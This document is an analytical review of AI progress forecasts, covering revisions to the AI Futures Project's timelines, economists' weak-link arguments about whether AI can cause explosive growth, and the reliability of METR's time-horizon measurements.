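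titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some data points than to others. Five of them reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031 and 2035. The sixth, a logistic curve with a ceiling at ten hours, never reaches it. He endorses none of them and thinks people should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project corrected the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had found and made a few smaller changes. These revisions moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. Lifland also agrees that the apparent acceleration in METR's data is weak evidence. But because of the conceptual arguments, he has become more confident that doubling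 times will shrink and thinks he should have given this more than a 45 percent probability.

So both sides agree that the data available in 2025 could not show which growth curve was right. titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The group answers that some decisions, such as whether to spend years at law school, depend on a guess about AI timelines anyway, and that an explicit guess is easier to correct. This is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it is not evidence for any particular value of d.

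### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* depicts a faster scenario than its authors' median forecast. While they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, and most of the other authors expected it later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, calls it roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder in April 2025 was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters was 2033.

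Forecast dates then moved later, mainly for reasons unrelated to the shape of the trend. In May 2025 the date from Lifland's time-horizon model moved back 18 months, 13 of them from properly allowing for diminishing returns to research and 5 from letting shrinking doublings begin at longer horizons instead of always at the start. The December 2025 model put Lifland's date about five years later than the original model did when it assumed shrinking doublings. The largest part of that change, about two years, came from expecting less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives.

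Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's shifted by a similar amount. New models continued METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

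By August the AI Futures Project was looking for methods that depended less on d. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and assumed that the Automated Coder arrives at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives spring 2028. The uplift estimate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, and the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

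Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

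The main reason was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They have not settled on an explanation for why the forecast was too low.

### What the November forecast assumes

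Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, and they differ in how much further acceleration they assume.

| Method | Date | Further acceleration assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | No; uplift grows exponentially |
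| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI automates | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Yes; each point adds a larger factor than the last |
| Davidson's toy model of a software explosion | During 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Yes, in runs where automation speeds up progress |

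The first three methods leave out further speed-up from automation, and two of them still give 2027. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore depends much less on shrinking doubling times than the 2025 forecasts did. It depends more on whether progress has already sped up as much as METR's assessment and Anthropic's figures suggest. Several of the methods share these inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be.

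Keeping only runs that also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moves the filtered model's dates later, because the speed-up has risen more slowly since then than in most runs that reach 1.7.

The forecast for white-collar work depends more on acceleration. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027, AI has ten months before 2028 to go from replacing researchers to beating top experts at virtually every task. If it arrives in late 2027, as several of the simpler methods suggest, AI has a few months at most. A 35 to 65 percent chance of reaching that level before 2028 therefore requires either an early arrival or very fast progress afterwards. The straight-line methods do not model progress after the arrival.

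## The case that capability can explode while output does not

Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. An economist could accept that and still expect the economy to grow by only a few percent a year. Output depends on every essential task, including physical work, so the tasks that improve slowest may limit growth no matter how good AI becomes at the rest.

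### Free tasks and scarce tasks

Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks free, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. With σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.5, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)²

The free tasks no longer limit output, which raises it by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, which raises output by the same factor again. If the displaced workers stayed idle, only the first factor would apply.

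| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Making 30 percent of tasks free roughly doubles output, and making half of them free quadruples it. Each gain happens only once, and output stays finite as long as any share of the tasks still needs people. Once a task is free, making AI better at it adds nothing to output. AI's capability could therefore grow superexponentially on a fixed set of tasks with no lasting effect on economic growth.

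A one-off gain can still bring fast growth while it lasts. If AI freed 30 percent of tasks over 15 years, this alone would add about 5 percent a year to output. If it freed them in five years, the gain would be about 15 percent a year.

Growth keeps accelerating only if AI takes over a rising percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, as it does in Korinek and Suh's simulations where the number of those tasks falls to zero in a straight line. Most of the acceleration then comes as AI takes over the last few tasks.

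As machines make some products cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on work that is hard to speed up. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care have become more expensive. The fastest-improving industries therefore count for less and less in total growth.

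Computers seem to fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If σ were above one, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. They cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, but argue that σ should be lower still because those estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

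### How much free cognitive work would be worth

Charles Jones (2026) makes the wider argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it may well speed up growth, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

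Jones's main historical evidence is that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, he lists electric light, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, none of which changed the long-run rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones suggests that AI could be the latest great idea that keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer, though he calls this view pessimistic.

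He also works out what free AI labour would be worth. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that it earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, making it free would multiply output by

(1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19

A gain of 19 percent is small for unlimited thinking at no cost. However, the calculation assumes that displaced knowledge workers stay idle. If they moved into physical jobs and doubled the labour there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. With σ at 0.5, the gains would be 50 percent without the move and 100 percent with it. These are all one-off gains, so they support Jones's claim that cheap thinking alone cannot cause an explosion in output, but they could still produce a decade of very unusual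 growth.

Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. When every link is essential, breaking one does great damage, and a malicious user could hack the financial system with a superhuman AI programmer.

According to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute. He also co-wrote the scenarios that the institute published. He and Tonetti were circulating the weak-links argument by January 2026, before the move, and it implies slower growth than Anthropic's chief executive predicts.

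### What automation added to past growth

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. A firm in their model switches to a machine just when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

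The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth. From 1950 to 2023, TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital earned 35 percent of income on average.

To split this growth into its parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

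Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this should have raised their productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. The actual figure, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, was 2.3 percent. That leaves at most −0.1 percent for the baseline, so machines must have improved faster than people by at least

(1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 ≈ 3.7

percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report 3.6 from unrounded data. The gap is at least 3 points in all six of the sectors they study, ranging from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

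They also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared, because weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks. This implies that growth depends mainly on how many tasks machines do, and much less on how well they do the ones they already have.

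The weakest part of this evidence is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in the software industry it would turn negative. Jones and Tonetti call this step a "heroic measurement". They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, which is plausible because work that is hard for people is often easy for machines.

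### Two projected paths

The second half of the paper adds a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate the loop at two speeds, one that continues the pattern of American business since 1950 and one in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

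| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

On the first path, growth accelerates for decades, but hardly anyone would notice. Some of the acceleration has little to do with AI, because the simulation assumes that a drag on TFP from other causes starts at 0.6 points a year and fades slowly to zero.

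The second path ends in a singularity, but getting there still takes about 40 years because growth explodes only once machines take over the last essential tasks. The path's early dates look too optimistic because it starts from twice the actual growth rate.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti approximate this by

(human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / GDP growth

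where a value above one means superexponential growth. People improve by an assumed 0.5 percent a year and GDP grows by 3 percent. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4 percent, the result is about 2. For business as a whole it is

(0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3 ≈ 0.98

The full model gives 0.95. At that value growth is not explosive, but if the population grew by 1 percent a year, the growth rate would climb very slowly to 19 percent.

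This result is close enough to 1 that a different σ could change the conclusion. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the formula would give 1.3, and even the ordinary pattern of past automation would eventually lead to an explosion. The slow path therefore shows that weak links can delay an explosion for a very long time, but not whether one will come. Jones and Tonetti make a similar point with three versions of the slow path that look the same for the next 75 years. In the first, people always keep 3 percent of tasks. In the second, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third, machines eventually do everything.

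The numbers have also changed between drafts, though the slow path remains slow in all of them. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the slow path 19 percent above trend by 2060, instead of 13 percent. In Jones's May slides, growth on the fast path reaches 13 percent by 2040.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas make a narrower claim in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Imas recently joined Google, so he has no obvious interest in playing AI down.

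They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by just 4.7 percent a year. If growth starts at 2 percent and rises steadily, it has to reach about 7.5 percent by the end of the period to produce the same doubling.

This check is useful against predictions of decades of double-digit growth, but less useful against forecasts of accelerating growth. If annual growth rose steadily from 2 to 10 percent over 15 years, the economy would end up only about 2.4 times as large, which should not seem absurd to someone who finds a doubling plausible.

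Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion once machines can replace workers. But they think one is unlikely soon, because it would require all five conditions on Moll's list: fast automation across the economy, continued spending on what AI makes cheap, enough demand and investment, no major cyber incident, and automated research.

The condition about spending fails if people instead spend their money on messy jobs that machines handle badly, products that need scarce physical inputs, or services they want from another person. Coffee may be an example of the last category. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines can already pour it, yet Starbucks baristas in Washington earned over $17 an hour in 2023.

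A list like this can make any outcome look unlikely. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But they are not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also spread through the economy faster. Automated research also matters more for sustaining double-digit growth than for reaching it once. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has a year of 15 percent growth in which general research contributes almost nothing, although the scenario assumes AI's own improvement as an input.

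Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. Even this would be at least double the current rate of about 2 percent. They have also bet that inflation-adjusted American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weak test of their baseline, because they would win even if growth reached 12 percent.

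### A threshold for coordination

Other work by Imas suggests that AI's economic effects could be gradual for years and then sudden. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), he and his co-authors distinguish competence at individual tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm.

As AI gets better at tasks such as writing and programming, wages and prices change gradually and people and machines divide the work differently, but industries keep roughly the same structure. If AI agents also become good enough at coordinating with one another, firms may be able to grow in ways they can't today. Imas and his co-authors argue that crossing a critical level of coordination could abruptly change employment, wages and the number of firms that dominate a market.

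In a weak-link model, coordination would be a task that limits all the others. Small effects while coordination remains a bottleneck would then be poor evidence of what happens once AI can do it.

EconoTimes also reports estimates for scientific research by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work would limit it. AI research could therefore explode while other sciences progress much more slowly.

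### How growth could accelerate despite bottlenecks

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine counterarguments to explosive growth, defined as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year, and concludes that none rules it out. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth is possible before the bottlenecks bind. Jones and Tonetti have since done this for human labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu offer a calculation for land, energy and other physical inputs.

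If AI can replace workers, an economy can build more AI workers along with more machines. Let β be the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more of everything the economy can build. Growth is superexponential if β and the returns to research add up to more than one. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for the returns means β only has to exceed 0.68. Inputs that nobody can produce more of, such as land, could therefore account for almost 32 percent of income without preventing an explosion.

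That threshold stays fixed only if σ is one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and fixed inputs earn 10 percent of income at the start. As machines become plentiful, the fixed inputs become more valuable. Once the stock of machines has grown about fourfold, their share passes 32 percent and the condition for superexponential growth fails. By then output has more than tripled, even without better technology. Fixed inputs could therefore end an explosion but still allow a very large acceleration first.

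Their second argument doesn't require technical progress. They estimate that computing power equal to one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If that much computing power could do the work of an average American worker, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year as long as the economy reinvested about a fifth of its output. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that AI can fully replace workers and that chips don't get more expensive as demand rises into the billions.

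Their third argument is that automating many tasks in a short time would cause a temporary surge. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports such a surge in its *GATE* model, where growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. This is compatible with the weak-links arithmetic, in which freeing 30 percent of tasks doubles output, since an economy growing by 20 percent a year doubles in about four years. Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough task automation overcomes bottlenecks in research too.

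Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the assumption that the last weak links will be human. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply.

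This would matter a great deal, because an economy can build power stations much faster than it can raise more people. But σ would still matter, since a shortage of energy can hold back output as a shortage of labour can. The forecast also depends on robots matching human workers by about the end of this decade, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI will soon master office work.

The Foundation for American Innovation raises a different objection to Erdil and Besiroglu's models, that increasing returns in one industry needn't carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with hamburgers. This argument is weaker against AI that can learn either trade than against specialised machines. The foundation expects AI to speed up growth substantially for a time,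 but doubts that growth will ever reach a sustained 30 percent.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have had growth rates above 10 percent many times. They could copy existing technology, which the leading economies cannot do, but their experience suggests that demand, construction and organisation do not by themselves rule out double-digit growth.

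### Growth forecasts

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. The table compares some of the figures, including three from Dario Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Sholto Douglas, as reported by Moll and Imas.

| Forecaster | Annual growth |
|---|---|
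| Jones and Tonetti, if past patterns continue | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% as a baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if all machines improve like computers | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Around 10–15% |
| Aschenbrenner, AI essayist | Possibly 30% or more within a decade |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Douglas, Anthropic researcher | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s |

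Moll and Imas read the last entry as growth of 100 percent a year. Douglas may mean something less extreme, since three doublings over ten years would require growth of about 23 percent a year.

Some forecasts from outside the AI industry are higher than 2.5 percent but still don't imply explosive growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham 2025), a collection of published estimates, includes one that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. That is about 0.7 percent a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain but far below anything AI insiders predict.

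The table overstates how much these forecasters disagree about the economy, because they also assume different rates of AI progress. In Karger and colleagues' survey, though, disagreement about the economy explained more of the difference between forecasts than disagreement about AI progress did.

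## Whether measured AI capability is speeding up

Most forecasts of shrinking doubling times are based on METR's time horizons, and some also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. It is harder to tell whether they are still accelerating, and whether AI is improving as quickly at work that a computer can't grade.

### How METR measures a time horizon

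*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and they spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts.

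Each AI then tries each task about eight times, and a computer scores the results. METR fits a curve to them:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The even chance at the horizon is an average, and success rates vary between tasks of that length. According to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

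With β at 1, an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons but grew at almost the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap at about two doublings, so if an AI succeeds at a task 50 percent of the time today, a successor would succeed 80 percent of the time 14 months later. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that would take about seven months.

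### From seven months to under four

The table shows METR's estimates from its original tasks and from the expanded set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Models released | Tasks | Days per doubling | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 | 166–240 |
| 2023 to 2025 | Original | 165 | 129–211 |
| 2023 to 2025 | Expanded | 131 | 107–161 |
| 2024 to 2025 | Original | 109 | not given |
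| 2024 to 2025 | Expanded | 89 | not given |

On either set of tasks, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. Switching to the new tasks also shortened the doubling time by about a fifth over the same period. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

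In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the main results, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about one work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

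The 3.6-month figure is about 110 days, which falls between the two estimates METR had already made in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. Progress is therefore faster than it was before 2023, but the fall from seven months to 3.6 doesn't show that it sped up further during 2026.

Combining different series can make the acceleration look smoother. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Adding 110 days for 2026 would make this look like a steady decline, but the first three figures predate METR's expanded tasks, which give shorter doubling times even for the same years.

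### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates of any single AI's time horizon are very uncertain. In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few tasks were left to measure the limit of its ability. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

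The human completion times for long tasks are also poorly supported. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its expanded suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every AI's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain. Plausible errors moved the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent.

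Errors that depend on the length of the task are more serious. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which other people had estimated how long a human would take. The horizon appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimated human times were too low for the easiest problems, which made the older models look worse than they were. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a similar bias in METR's data. If the strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than METR's estimate.

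A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 26 AIs on the expanded tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

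This could explain part of the speed-up, because leading models passed through that easy range between 2023 and early 2025. It can't explain the later growth, which was on the harder part of the scale. The horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.3 months.

Time horizons may also lose their meaning as they get longer. Cotra points out that a team can divide up a year-long software project but can't usefully divide up the debugging of one small error. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. She doubts this will fully work, since breaking up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

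Her forecasts illustrate how hard it is to extrapolate the trend. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised that to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a work week is between the two, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

### One jump or continuous acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of the shape of AI capability growth. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data, using AI models from about 2022 or 2023 onwards. It checked each curve's predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This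 method penalises curves that fit past data closely but predict badly.

One of the eight curves was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The other six allowed different kinds of acceleration, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time.

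Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

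The data therefore fit two explanations. Developers may have found a better way to train AI in 2024, which moved capability to a faster exponential path. Or growth may be superexponential, and people only noticed it in 2024. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a hyperbola, but those data ended in March 2025, when there were few reasoning models.

Both explanations predict similar results for some time. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The table compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10 percent after each doubling.

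| Months from now | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 130 hours | 130 hours |
| 12 | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| 18 | 1,300 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 24 | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours |

After a year the paths differ by a factor of 1.4, while the range for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. The average doubling time is a better guide. On the accelerating path it would be 3.1 months in the first year and 1.8 months in the second. METR's long-run estimate has an error of about 20 percent either way. Even with that precision, data from the first year would probably not be enough to tell whether growth is accelerating, but data from the second should be.

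The clearest test would use only models released since late 2024. If their doubling time stays the same through 2027, a single jump is the better explanation. If it keeps falling, growth is superexponential. Progress could also slow. Reasoning models improved partly because companies shifted computing power into reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises on problems and learns from its score. Companies can't keep increasing that share forever, so if the shift caused the faster pace, progress should slow once it ends.

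The latest ECI scores give a little support to continued acceleration. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 11 November newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the increase from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 was about 19 points a year. However, a comparison of two models is much noisier than a fitted trend, and one high-scoring release isn't enough to establish a faster rate.

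A philosophical objection is that capability has no natural scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that "improving exponentially" only means something if each step on the scale is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has this property, and the faster growth in both since 2024 might come from a distortion they share. This is a good reason not to say that AI has become twice as capable. It matters less for forecasting when AI will manage tasks of a given length, though that forecast still depends on which tasks METR includes.

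### Work that a computer can't grade

WeirdML is the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that a single straight line fitted best. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts WeirdML scores into human working time, also found that one curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well. The conversion relies on language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, unlike in most knowledge work.

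METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who expects AI to affect the economy slowly, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

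These results show that AI is behind on judgment, but not how quickly it is catching up, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved on them about as fast as on the others. However, a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks, so they are only a partial guide to work such as choosing a research direction.

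### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI's performance on benchmarks with its performance on the work that OpenAI and Google researchers give it. Naam uses OpenAI's November report and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon to estimate AI's time horizon inside each company, meaning the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. For the same models, he estimates that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model from any company, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

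OpenAI's success rates, which measure how often AI agents completed tasks without help, support the low figure. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports the rise shown in the table. The last two rows come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
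| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation, but its 80 percent horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

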